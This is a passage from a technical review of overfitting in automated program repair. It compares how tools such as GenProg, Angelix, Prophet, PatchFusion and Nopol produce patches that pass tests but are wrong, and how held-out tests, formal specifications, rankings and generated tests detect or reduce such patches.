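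The largest effect came from the origin of the tests. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, so that the tools used the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation, the patches scored much lower. One student's function for the median of three numbers shows how this can happen. It returned nothing sensible for inputs such as (8, 2, 6), where the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second. It still passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. Using the generated tests, GenProg produced a patch that included this rule:

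```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the generated tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its median happens to be the third number. The instructor's suite has all six orderings of 2, 6 and 8. The patched function fails on (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2), so it does worse on that suite than the original did.

With a different random seed and the same tests, GenProg instead made the function return the third number whenever neither of the others was the median. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues say that it still contains incorrect checks for equal numbers, but those checks are right, because if two of three numbers are equal, their value is the median. For this bug, the random seed determined whether GenProg returned a correct patch or a harmful one.

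However, swapping the suites changes both the tests used to build the patches and the tests used to judge them. If the instructor's tests are harder to pass, patches built with the generated tests would score lower even if they were equally good. Judging both groups of patches with a third suite would have shown whether the patches themselves differed in quality. KLEE's tests also got their expected outputs from a correct solution, which someone repairing a real program doesn't have.

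### Minimising and combining patches

GenProg's developers had suggested that minimising a patch reduces overfitting, since a small change is less likely to treat the training tests as special cases. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after minimisation and found no significant difference in how many tests they passed, whichever suite had guided the repair. They therefore also found no sign that minimisation removes changes needed only for untested inputs.

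Simplification did help the evolved Push programs described earlier. The results may differ because a program evolved from random code can contain many surplus instructions that affect unseen inputs, while a GenProg patch is a few edits to a program that a person wrote, so there is less to remove. The experiments also used different measures, since the Push experiment counted fully general programs and the GenProg experiment compared test scores.

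Smith and colleagues also tested whether combining several patches for a bug by voting would improve on the individual patches. If the patches make different mistakes, the most common output might be right even when each patch is sometimes wrong. For every program and training suite for which GenProg found at least three patches in 20 runs, they built a combined program that ran all of them and returned the most frequent output. It did no better than the individual patches. Voting gave TrpAutoRepair a statistically significant but negligible improvement, and only when it had used the generated tests for repair. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the patches share, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the patches were not diverse enough.

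### Comparison with the students

The students also overfitted. Many of their final versions passed the instructor's tests but failed some of the generated ones. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' scores and either tool's, although the students' scores varied more. It is unclear which group did slightly better, because the students have the highest mean in the paper's text but GenProg has the highest in a chart caption. In an earlier technical report on 956 of the bugs, Smith and colleagues had said that the students overfitted more than the tools did with the instructor's tests.

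The comparison is also uneven, because the students had the written requirements but never saw the tests, while the tools had the tests but no requirements. The result does show that passing a test suite is weak evidence of correctness for beginners' code too, but it gives no reason to think that professional developers overfit as much.

The programs are tiny, and GenProg and TrpAutoRepair share much of their design. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of how researchers validate patches, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the benefit of stronger suites as shown only for small programs. The held-out suites are also small, so some patches that passed every test were probably still wrong. Smith and colleagues recommend that future evaluations hold out at least some tests that run the same code as the failing test, because a test of an unrelated feature would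 pass whether or not the patch was correct.

### Overfitting in semantics-based repair

Semantics-based tools take their constraints from the same incomplete tests. Le and colleagues measured how much these tools overfit. They tested Angelix, its predecessor SemFix, and two versions of Angelix with different synthesisers. One version used CVC4, and the other used Enumerative, which tries expressions in order of size.

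Le and colleagues used 315 IntroClass programs, excluding duplicates and programs whose output Angelix couldn't handle. They also used about 650 bugs from Codeflaws, a benchmark of 3,902 faults in programs submitted to the programming contest site Codeforces. They chose Codeflaws bugs that suit semantics-based tools, such as a wrong comparison or a condition that is too strict. Contestants can see an average of three tests per program, and the tools used these for repair. The organisers keep about 40 more hidden, and these served as held-out tests.

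Each percentage is the share of patches that failed at least one held-out test, so lower is better. The first two columns of results differ in which IntroClass test suite guided the repair.

| Tool | IntroClass, instructor's tests | IntroClass, generated tests | Codeflaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 56 of 77 (73%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
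| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 58 of 61 (95%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 73 of 83 (88%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

Angelix had the lowest rate in every column. Le and colleagues suggest that one reason is that Angelix prefers patches that resemble the expression being replaced, while CVC4 and Enumerative ignore that expression. A faulty program is usually close to a correct one, so the original expression contains information that the tests lack. Preferring similar patches should help most on the chosen Codeflaws bugs, where the error is often a single operator.

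The origin of the tests made almost no difference to Angelix or SemFix, but the other two versions did much worse with generated tests. The poor results that Smith and colleagues got with KLEE's tests therefore depend on the repair tool as well as on the tests being generated.

Le and colleagues also conclude that the size of the training suite matters less for semantics-based repair than it did for GenProg. On IntroClass, Angelix's rate fell only from 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests to 75% with all of them. The effect appears larger on Codeflaws, where Angelix's rate was 88% with a quarter of the visible tests, 79% with three quarters and 54% with all of them. The other three tools also had their lowest rates on Codeflaws with the full suite.

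Overfitting also depends on how the tool uses the tests. Angelix normally derives its constraints from two tests and adds another only when a candidate fails it. Using every test from the start reduced its overfitting rate on IntroClass from 75% to 70% but raised it on Codeflaws from 54% to 81%, as the number of patches grew from 81 to 126. Le and colleagues think the few visible tests in Codeflaws were too weak to reject the additional patches.

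The synthesisers often found good patches for different programs, which makes voting more promising than it was for repeated runs of GenProg. Le and colleagues tried voting on nine bugs in real Java programs, with a Java version of Angelix, and counted a patch as correct only if simple rewriting could turn it into the developers' fix. The patch that most synthesisers agreed on was correct for seven bugs, while no single synthesiser was correct for more than six. For one of the other two bugs, CVC4 and Enumerative produced the same wrong patch and outvoted Angelix's correct one. Nine bugs are too few to show that voting works, but the results suggest that it needs synthesisers with different designs.

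### Specifications in place of held-out tests

A formal specification defines what must be true for every valid input, not just for a sample. It usually has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what the result must satisfy. Together they form a contract. For `larger`, the postcondition would be that the result is at least as big as both arguments and equal to one of them.

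In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues checked IntroClass patches against contracts they wrote for the six assignments. They translated each patched program into C# and ran Pex on it. Pex, a bug-finding tool, runs a program, records the conditions that determined its path, and uses a solver to find inputs that make the program take a different path or violate the contract.

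Pex can find faults that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Suppose a patch for `larger` is correct except when `b` is 7. Random tests would hardly ever include that number, and a person writing tests would have no reason to choose it. Pex would try it because the program compares `b` with 7.

In a 2025 follow-up, *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-hour limit on each repair. The tools started with all the IntroClass tests, 13 to 18 per assignment, and then got about 100 or 1,000 more. Where practical, the added tests covered every input within a small range. For the median assignment, which takes three numbers, they covered all 125 triples of whole numbers from −2 to 2, and then all 1,000 from −5 to 4. The expected outputs came from a correct solution.

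| Tool and number of programs | Tests for repair | Patches | Accepted by Pex | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix, 359 | Original | 89 | 23 | 5 |
| | About 100 more | 36 | 33 | 47 |
| | About 1,000 more | 20 | 16 | 69 |
| Nopol, 297 | Original | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| | About 100 more | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| | About 1,000 more | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| GenProg, 570 | Original | 127 | 30 | 2 |
| | About 100 more | 256 | 10 | 135 |
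| | About 1,000 more | 193 | 11 | 237 |

With about 100 extra tests, almost all of Angelix's patches were acceptable, and it found ten more good ones than with the original tests, because rejecting a wrong patch gave it the chance to find a right one. With about 1,000 extra tests, it ran out of time more often and found fewer good patches than with the original tests. The larger suites didn't slow Nopol down, because it discards tests it considers redundant. They removed most of its wrong patches but led to no new correct ones.

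The GenProg figures are hard to believe. Any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the original one, yet GenProg found twice as many with the larger suite. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the tool's randomness. But 67 of those patches were for the median and supposedly passed all 125 triples, which include every ordering of three numbers, including ties. Pex rejected all 67. A median function that only compares its inputs must be correct if it passes those triples, so a fault in the test harness seems more likely than chance.

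The fourth tool, AutoFix, repairs programs in the Eiffel language and generates its own tests from their contracts. Given 477 programs, it returned only one patch, which Pex rejected. The tools worked on translations of IntroClass into different languages, and some bugs disappeared in translation, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Zemín and colleagues also used Pex to check how well held-out tests identify correct patches. They took the patches that Le and colleagues had archived and removed duplicates, which left 2,120. Of these, 422 passed all the IntroClass tests, but only 80 of those passed the check with Pex. About 81% of the patches that passed the tests were therefore wrong.

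That figure overstates the error to expect in a typical experiment. The archive holds many variants of patches for the same student programs, and it isn't clear which experiments they came from. Most of the gap comes from one assignment, finding the smallest of four numbers, where 283 patches passed the tests and Pex accepted 11. For the assignment to find a median, Pex accepted about half of the patches that passed. If we count student programs instead of patches, 61 had at least one patch that passed the tests, and 16 had one that Pex accepted. Even so, the rates Le and colleagues reported are almost certainly too low.

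Pex can miss faults too, because it explores only a limited number of paths. Zemín and colleagues count a patch as a fix if Pex finds nothing wrong, so their counts of correct patches may be too high. A program verifier can prove that a patch satisfies its contract on every valid input, which held-out tests cannot do.

In *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) used formal verification to check patches from seven repair tools. They started with Java programs they had formally specified and verified, then made faulty variants with exactly one bug each. The verifier showed that some patches overfitted but about 59% were correct. They also found changes in program complexity and numeric problems, which counts of overfitting patches don't capture.

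A rate of 59% is far better than the 26% for Angelix or the 24% for GenProg with the original IntroClass tests. Both studies used specifications, so a more lenient check is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The bugs probably matter more, because a verified program with one fault needs one repair, while a student's program may contain several misunderstandings, only some of which the tests reveal. It is hard to generalize from either rate without a description of the bugs and test suites used.

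A wrong patch can still satisfy a formal specification that omits a requirement. Specifications are also much easier to write for a median function than for a web server. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025), an experience report on industrial code, identifies the limited expressiveness of JML, a specification language for Java, as a current obstacle. It reports that specifications were useful for errors in logic and string handling, but of little value for well-understood errors such as null pointers.

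*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that overfitting is an inherent limit of program repair that follows from undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can answer certain questions for every program. This argument conflates undecidability with the lack of a specification. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a specification, but a verifier can still decide this for many particular patches. The lack of a specification is a separate problem that would remain even if every question about programs were decidable. If `larger` accepted only the numbers from 0 to 9, a computer could check all 100 pairs instantly, but someone would still have to specify the right answers.

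## Search-space measurements and repair methods that rank or restrict patches

Held-out tests measure how often a tool's patches are wrong, but not whether its search space contained better ones. A tool that stops at the first plausible patch may miss a correct one later in its search. Long and Rinard (2016) examined these search spaces in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* and found that correct patches were rare and that plausible but wrong ones were often far more common. A tool therefore needs some basis besides the tests for choosing among plausible patches. Researchers have tried favoring patches that resemble human fixes, banning suspicious edits, preferring small changes and, more recently, ranking patches by their likelihood under a language model.

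### How Long and Rinard enumerated the patches

Long and Rinard studied two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 GenProg benchmark bugs that remain after removing the 36 deliberate changes in behaviour. Both tools search the same patches, but in different orders. They rank a program's statements by how likely each is to be at fault, then apply a fixed set of edits to the top 200. An edit can tighten or loosen an `if` condition, put a new condition on a statement, insert a conditional `return` or jump, initialise memory, or swap one variable, constant or function for another.

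A new condition could take many forms, so the tools first insert a placeholder and check whether any sequence of true and false values for it would make the tests pass. If none would, they skip every condition that could have gone there. Otherwise they look for a real condition that produces suitable values. In the standard version, a condition can only check whether a variable equals or doesn't equal a constant, and the constant must be a value the variable had during a failing test. For `larger`, this allows the overfitting condition `b != 7` but not the correct one, `a > b`.

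Long and Rinard then varied the size of the space by using the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, with or without each of two extensions, which makes 16 spaces per bug. One extension lets conditions use < and > and compare two variables. The other lets the tools replace a value with a short expression such as `x + y`. For `larger`, the first extension would add `a > b`, but also `b < 7` and `a > 2`, which pass both tests and are wrong on other inputs.

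For each bug and space, they had the tools print the candidates and looked for a correct patch. They found one for 24 of the 69 bugs in at least one space. For these 24, they ran both tools on every space for 12 hours and recorded every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first. The search for correct patches therefore covers each entire space, but the counts of plausible patches cover only the candidates the tools could test in 12 hours.

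### Plausible and correct patches per bug

For 15 of the 24 bugs, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any bug was four. Plausible patches were much more common outside PHP. In the standard space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the 11 bugs in other programs, and only seven were correct. For the 13 PHP bugs, it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other programs has.

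They summarise the ratio outside PHP as typically hundreds or up to a thousand plausible patches for each correct one, but the ratio varies widely between bugs. One libtiff bug had 1,703 plausible patches and another had 328, with one correct patch each. A gzip bug had 14 plausible patches with one correct, and a bug in the arithmetic library gmp had three with two correct. Three libtiff bugs account for 89% of the plausible patches outside PHP, so the high ratios come mostly from one program with a weak test suite. For five of the PHP bugs, the only plausible patch that Prophet found was correct.

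### Why a larger space can produce fewer repairs

The table shows Prophet's results when it returned the first plausible patch. The last three columns divide up the bugs that had a correct patch in the search space.

| Statements | Extensions | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
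| 200 | None | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | Both | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 300 | None | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | None | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 | Both | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard one, but one tool's correct repairs fell from 15 to 6 and SPR's fell from 11 to 7. Some losses occurred because a wrong patch passed the tests first, and others because the tool ran out of time. Weak tests contribute to both problems. A tool can reject a candidate as soon as it fails one test, but it has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes.

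Long and Rinard write that the extensions never increased the number of bugs for which a correct patch came first. Their summary tables include one exception, where the value extension raised Prophet's total from 12 to 13 with 100 statements. A search space can also be too small, since results improved when the number of statements rose from 100 to 200.

A repair tool can fix fewer bugs even when its search space contains correct patches for more of them. Suppose the space contains a correct patch for four of ten bugs, and each of the four has five plausible patches, one of which is correct. A tool that tests candidates in random order and returns the first that passes fixes 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 bugs on average. If a richer space contains a correct patch for six of the bugs, but each of the six has 20 plausible patches, still with only one correct, the average falls to 6 × 1/20 = 0.3.

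Now suppose that a ranking makes the correct patch w times as likely to come first as any particular wrong one. If there are n wrong patches, the correct one comes first with probability

w / (w + n)

In the richer space n is 19, so a ranking with w = 19 succeeds half the time and fixes three bugs on average. If n rose to 99, the same ranking would succeed only 16% of the time. The ranking therefore has to improve as the space grows to keep the same success rate.

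### Prophet's model of human patches

SPR orders its patches by hand-written rules. It first tries changing existing conditions, then adding `if` statements, then replacing or copying code. *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, the 2015 paper that introduced SPR, reports that a correct patch came first for 11 of the 19 bugs whose standard search space contained one.

Prophet replaces these rules with a model learned from fixes that developers made in open-source projects. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, give each candidate patch a score:

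score = (1 − β)ʳ × exp(θ · φ)

The first factor depends on r, the rank of the statement that the patch changes. Long and Rinard set β to 0.02, so moving about 34 places down the ranking halves this factor. In the second factor, φ is a list of 3,515 yes/no features of the patch, and θ holds a learned weight for each. Their product, θ · φ, is the sum of the weights of the features that the patch has. Dividing every score by the total for all candidates would turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

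Of Prophet's features, 455 describe the kind of edit and the kinds of statement near it. The other 3,060 relate how the patch uses a variable or constant to how the nearby code uses it. For example, one might record that the patch checks a variable that is also an argument to a nearby function call. The features ignore variable names, so Prophet can apply what it learned from one program to another.

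To learn the weights, Prophet takes each human fix and generates other edits that it could have made at or near the same place. It then adjusts θ to give the human fix as large a share of the total score as possible. Because this doesn't require compiling or testing the old programs, many more fixes can be used as training data. But Prophet doesn't check whether the alternatives are wrong, so some may be correct. The model therefore learns which edits developers chose, which is only indirect evidence of which edits are correct.

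One PHP bug shows how this can help. The function `isset` checks whether a value exists, but checking a position beyond the end of a string could trigger an error message. The developers fixed this by putting a condition on the line that issues the message. Another plausible patch returns from the function before the code that fills in its result, and the failing test doesn't check that result. The learned weights penalise a `return` inserted before an assignment, so Prophet tried the developers' fix first. Long and Rinard had trained the model on seven projects other than PHP.

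Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 19 bugs. Without the features that relate a patch's variables and constants to the surrounding code, the number fell to 10. Both versions found a correct patch for 18 bugs within 12 hours, so the features helped by ranking correct patches earlier. With only 19 bugs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The search-space study also estimates how much a ranking helps a developer who reviews up to ten plausible patches per bug and stops at a correct one. With Prophet's order in the standard space, the developer would find a correct patch for 16 of the 24 bugs after 84 reviews, compared with about 12.5 bugs after roughly 125 reviews if the same patches came in random order. Most of the gain is outside PHP, where the number of bugs fixed rises from 2.1 to 5. For PHP it rises only from 10.4 to 11, because the tests have already removed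 most of the wrong patches.

### Forbidden edits and narrower spaces

A tool can also exclude certain edits. In 2016, Tan and colleagues proposed doing this with anti-patterns, which are general rules against edits such as deleting a check or adding an early exit. They added the rules to GenProg and SPR and reported that the resulting patches deleted less functionality and pointed more accurately to the faulty code.

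The rules address the most common kind of wrong patch in the manual audits. However, a ban is less flexible than a ranking, because the search can never produce a forbidden patch, however long it runs. Long and Rinard note that every correct patch from GenProg, RSRepair and AE in the 2015 audit was equivalent to a single deletion. Banning every deletion would have eliminated all of those tools' correct patches along with most of their wrong ones. Anti-patterns are more selective, but a rule against deleting checks would still forbid the developers' fix for one of the Python bugs, which removed an `if` statement. A ban may also lead the search to a different wrong patch. For example, a tool that can't delete the line in `larger` can still make it depend on `b != 7`.

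Designing a search space for one kind of bug avoids some of these problems, but the resulting tool can't repair other kinds. ClearView, which handles only certain security holes, needed to try at most three candidate patches for each of the nine Firefox holes it closed.

### Preference for small changes

Several semantics-based tools select the patch that changes the program least, on the assumption that the original is nearly correct. DirectFix (2015) searches for a patch that passes the tests and keeps as much of the original code as possible. Qlose (2016) also measures how much a patch changes the way the program runs on its tests. S3 (2017) ranks candidates by a combination of how much they change the code and how much they change the way it runs.

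The two kinds of distance can rank patches differently, and either can rank a wrong patch first. In `larger`, deleting the faulty line is a smaller edit than adding the right condition to it. If we instead prefer patches that run the same lines as the original on the passing test, (4, 4), we rule out the deletion, because the original runs `result = a;` on that test. But we also rule out the correct condition `a > b`. The line still runs under `a >= b`, which is also correct, but it runs under the wrong condition `b != 7` too, so those two patches rank equally.

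Angelix prefers patches that stay close to the original program, and its lower overfitting rate on Codeflaws suggests that this preference helps on average. The versions without the preference also used different synthesisers, so it may not explain the whole gap. Minimising GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, but minimisation only shrinks a patch that the search has already chosen and doesn't choose between different fixes.

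### Context and invariants

GenProg can copy a statement from anywhere in the program. CapGen, a 2018 Java repair tool, favours code whose surroundings resemble those of the repair location, and its developers reported that most of its plausible patches were correct. Prophet also uses context. It fixed five fewer bugs when Long and Rinard removed its variable and constant features, which gives some idea of how much context can matter.

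Information from running the program has been less useful to GenProg. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* tests a version that uses invariants, which are conditions that always appear to hold at a given point in the program. The tool Daikon infers them by running the faulty program on its tests. The search records which invariants each candidate reaches and which it breaks. To guide the search when many candidates have the same test score, it favours candidates whose records differ most from the rest of the population, as well as those that pass more tests.

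An earlier experiment had found that this made the search more varied, but found no significant improvement in how often or how efficiently it succeeded. The later experiment tested whether the patches were better, using ten runs on each of four small student programs. Of the new version's 26 patches, 13 passed all the held-out tests, compared with 12 of 25 for ordinary GenProg. For one program every patch from both versions passed, and for another none did. For almost every program, the patches were also indistinguishable from one another by two measures of behaviour.

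Four programs are too few to rule out a benefit. GenProg's limited set of edits can't explain the result, though, because the experiment used only bugs that at least one of the two versions was known to be able to fix. More likely, the method rewards candidates for being different, which doesn't necessarily make them better. ClearView also uses invariants, but it treats a broken invariant as a sign that something has gone wrong, whereas in the modified GenProg breaking one can improve a candidate's chances.

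### Likelihood under a language model

A language model trained on code assigns a probability to each token, such as a name or symbol, given the code around it. This amounts to a preference over patches, learned from far more code than a collection of past fixes contains. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, tested whether it favours correct patches. They use entropy to mean how improbable a piece of code is under the model, and score a patch by the change:

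entropy-delta = entropy of the original code − entropy of the patched code

If the original line has an entropy of 1.0 and its replacement has 0.5, the score is +0.5, which means the new line is more typical of code in that position.

One of their examples is a bug in a charting library, which the developers fixed by checking that an object exists before using it. TBar, a tool that fills in templates of common fixes, found a plausible but wrong patch on its 19th attempt and the correct patch on its 70th. The wrong patch had an entropy-delta of −1.18 and the correct one 0.25, so ranking by this score would put the correct one ahead. A patch that failed the tests scored −0.39, higher than the wrong patch that passed, so the score doesn't simply predict test results.

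The main comparison covered 1,290 plausible patches for 197 Defects4J bugs, with exactly one correct patch per bug. Ranking with InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that is very small by current standards, put the correct patch first for 127 bugs (64%). Shibboleth, an earlier tool that ranks patches by their similarity to the original code and by test coverage, did so for 85. Random choice would pick the correct patch for at least 33 bugs on average.

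Likelihood therefore favoured correct patches, but part of the advantage may come from memorised fixes. InCoder's training data included public code from GitHub, and the bugs come from open-source projects whose fixes are public. Yang, Kolak and colleagues argue that the risk is lower because the patches in one of their datasets were collected in 2023, after the models' training data ends. The collection date doesn't lower the risk for correct patches that match fixes the developers published years earlier. They also report that GPT-4 fixed the charting bug and named the commit containing the developers' fix.

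Every bug in this comparison had a correct patch to find. In practice there may be none, and a ranking will still put an incorrect patch first. The score is less useful for deciding whether to accept a patch at all. In a second dataset, accepting every patch with a positive entropy-delta would have let through 38% of the incorrect ones.

Yang, Kolak and colleagues also explain why code can be wrong even when an ideal language model assigns it a high probability. The training data contains bugs. The model scores one token at a time, so it may score several readable lines with a subtle error higher than a single correct line that is hard to follow. And whether code is correct depends on what the developers intended, which the surrounding code may not show.

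### Selecting and combining candidates from several systems

Language models now also write candidate patches, and a user can collect many for one bug. Wu and colleagues connect this with Long and Rinard's result, noting that more samples give a selector more chances to find a valid fix but also more chances to encounter a patch that exploits an incomplete check. They caution that the ratios measured for SPR and Prophet apply only to those tools.

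Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, tested a selector called PatchFusion on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. They gave it patches that six coding agents had already submitted. The best agent had solved 396 issues, and the six had solved 443 between them. PatchFusion produced one patch per issue and solved 426. On a multilingual benchmark of 300 issues, with patches from seven models, it solved 236, compared with 218 for the best model and 263 for all seven combined.

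PatchFusion chooses among candidate patches without running tests or querying a model. It counts identical patches, groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, and picks a representative from the group with the best support. It then breaks the patches into small edits. It can keep or add edits that appear in at least two candidates and drop unsupported ones.

This last step can build a fix that no agent submitted. In one issue, Django started a database shell with an empty set of environment variables instead of passing on the existing ones. The fix required edits in two places. All six agents' patches failed, but three had the right edit for one place and three had the right edit for the other. PatchFusion combined the two edits, and the result passed. But combining edits added only five solved issues on SWE-bench Verified and six on the multilingual benchmark, so most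 of the gain over the best single system came from choosing among whole patches.

Voting among repeated runs of GenProg hardly helped in the IntroClass experiment, because the patches shared mistakes. Six agents built by different teams are more likely to make different mistakes. But they may still all misread an ambiguous issue the same way, and then agreement would favour the wrong patch.

PatchFusion ignores test results when choosing a patch, so it can't favor one for exploiting the tests, although the agents may already have fitted their patches to tests they could run. But an issue counts as solved if the final patch passes the benchmark's official tests. The 426 patches are therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many are correct or whether PatchFusion reduces overfitting.

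### Correct patches that look unusual

Ranking patches by resemblance to past human fixes can put an unusual but correct patch far down the list. A model of typical code would probably have scored Nopol's odd-looking but correct patch for the timer bug in the Java audit poorly. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' fixes, and some changed a different part of the program. Some of those 45 may still look ordinary, since a bug can have several ordinary fixes.

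A tool that ranks patches can still reach an unusual one if it keeps searching, because ranking only changes the order. Prophet found correct patches for 18 of the 19 bugs. But for one PHP bug, the correct patch was 83rd of 92 plausible ones, and few developers would read that far. Further searching is therefore little help if the tool returns a single patch, and it can't recover a patch that the tool has banned.

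Every repair tool has to try patches in some order, and an order that ignores past fixes also misses correct patches. With up to ten patches reviewed per bug, Prophet's order led to more correct patches than a random order, even though it ranked some correct ones low. Missing an unusual correct patch can be acceptable if the ranking finds several ordinary ones.

That advantage may be slightly overstated, because the evaluation also favours patches that resemble human fixes. All the patches that Long and Rinard accepted as correct match the developers' own. They say that correct and incorrect patches were easy to tell apart for these bugs, but they could easily have missed an odd-looking correct patch if there was one among the 1,703 plausible patches for the libtiff bug.

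## Experiments that add tests or other checks during repair

Ranking changes which passing patch a tool returns, but it doesn't strengthen the tests. Researchers have also tried giving the tool more evidence while it works, so that fewer wrong patches pass. New inputs are easy to generate. EvoSuite, a tool that writes unit tests for Java, often produces dozens of tests in one run. It is harder to determine what output each input should give.

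### Expected outputs copied from the faulty program

Developers normally use EvoSuite to catch regressions. It runs the current program on each input and writes an assertion that the output must stay the same. During repair, the current program contains the bug, so an assertion can require the wrong output. For `larger`, the faulty function that always returns its first argument, EvoSuite could correctly assert that `larger(9, 7)` must return 9 but wrongly assert that `larger(1, 6)` must return 1.

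If a patch had to satisfy both assertions, the first would correctly rule out deleting the faulty line and using the condition `b != 7`, but the second would rule out the correct condition, `a > b`. Of the four patches compared earlier, only the incomplete fix that special-cases (2, 7) passes both assertions and the original suite.

### Adding generated tests to Nopol's constraints

Yu and colleagues designed a method called UnsatGuided to filter out wrong assertions like the one for (1, 6). They tried it with Nopol, the semantics-based tool that changes or adds `if` conditions. Nopol first looks for a patch using only the developers' tests. If it finds one, EvoSuite generates tests for the files that the patch changes. UnsatGuided then adds one generated test to the suite and runs Nopol again, with a time limit of twice what the first patch took. If Nopol finds a patch, the test stays in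 the suite and the new patch replaces the old one. If it finds none, UnsatGuided discards the test and tries the next.

The name comes from "unsatisfiable". Each test constrains the condition Nopol has to write, and a wrong assertion may contradict the developers' tests, so that no condition satisfies them all. Whether there is a contradiction depends on which conditions Nopol can write. If a tool could only compare `a` with `b`, no condition would treat (1, 6) differently from (2, 7), and the wrong assertion for `larger` would cause a contradiction. If the tool could also use constants, `b != 7` would satisfy both tests and the wrong assertion would stay.

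Yu and colleagues predicted that adding EvoSuite's tests would help with regressions but not with incomplete fixes, because EvoSuite copies the expected outputs from the faulty program. The copied output is right for inputs the program handles correctly, so the test can stop a patch from breaking that behaviour, but it is wrong for inputs that trigger the bug. Even if every wrong assertion were discarded, Nopol would have only the developers' tests for those inputs. The same limit applies to any method that copies its expected outputs from the faulty program.

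Yu and colleagues tested UnsatGuided on the 224 Defects4J bugs from the Java audit. Nopol found a first patch for 42 of them, and they ran UnsatGuided on most of these with 30 random seeds for EvoSuite. To judge the patches, they pooled the tests from all the seeds and used the developers' fixed program to correct the wrong assertions. The table shows how the average number of failing tests changed. Six bugs appear in both rows.

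| Problem with Nopol's first patch | Bugs | Fewer failures | No change | More failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Incomplete fix | 13 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

For six of the 19 bugs, the regressions disappeared with every seed. One other patch, which had caused no regressions at first, now caused some. The tests used to evaluate the patches included those used to guide the repair, and all of them came from the same generator, so handwritten tests might show a smaller improvement.

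The results for wrong assertions also fit the prediction, since UnsatGuided could detect them only where the developers' tests already determined the correct result. EvoSuite generated at least one wrong assertion for 17 bugs. UnsatGuided discarded all of them for four bugs, where Nopol's first patch already gave the right results on the inputs concerned. It kept all or nearly all of them for the other 13, which were the bugs with incomplete fixes.

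The number of fully correct patches rose only from two to three out of 42. Another 14 of Nopol's first patches passed every pooled test, but Yu and colleagues judged them wrong after reading them, so the generated inputs did not expose their errors.

The generated tests did reveal mistakes in the earlier audit, which had counted five Nopol patches as correct. Three of the five failed these tests. Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that audit, re-examined the three patches and concluded that they were incorrect.

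### Choosing the patch that fails the fewest generated tests

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) had earlier tried a simpler method in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*. They ran jGenProg, the Java version of GenProg, for two hours, collected all the plausible patches it found, and returned the one that failed the fewest EvoSuite tests. They called this method MinImpact because it favours the patch that changes the program's behaviour least.

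A correct patch fails every test that asserts the buggy behaviour, so MinImpact favours patches that fix less on inputs that trigger the bug. jGenProg alone had returned wrong patches for 22 bugs, and MinImpact found no correct patch for any of them in 30 runs. jGenProg alone had also returned correct patches for five bugs, but for four of these, some runs with MinImpact did not find a correct patch.

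The selection rule may not have caused all of these losses, since the random seed also changed jGenProg's search. For one of the four bugs, jGenProg found a correct patch in 22 of 30 runs and averaged only 0.7 patches per run, so the other eight runs probably found no patch at all.

### Checks for crashes and memory errors

Some faults can be detected without knowing the expected output. For example, a program shouldn't crash on any input or read memory that it has already released. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, used this to build Opad, a filter for C patches. Opad generates inputs with the fuzzer AFL, which randomly changes the developers' test inputs and keeps the results that take new paths through the program. Valgrind then checks each run for memory errors and leaks.

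Opad rejects a patch if the patched program does worse than the original on any test. The simpler rule of rejecting every patch that fails a test would have thrown out correct patches for 53% of the bugs in the experiment, because large programs have other bugs that the repair tool was never meant to fix.

The experiment tested Opad on patches that GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR generated for 45 bugs from the GenProg benchmark. Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%), but 248 of those 321 were for a single libtiff bug. Without that bug, it rejected 73 of 179 (41%).

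Opad also rejected the correct patch for the same libtiff bug. The faulty program stopped early on certain images. The correct patch let it continue until it reached an outdated assertion, which aborted it. The patched program therefore crashed on inputs that hadn't crashed the original, but because of the assertion, not the patch. The libtiff developers fixed the assertion after Yang and colleagues reported it.

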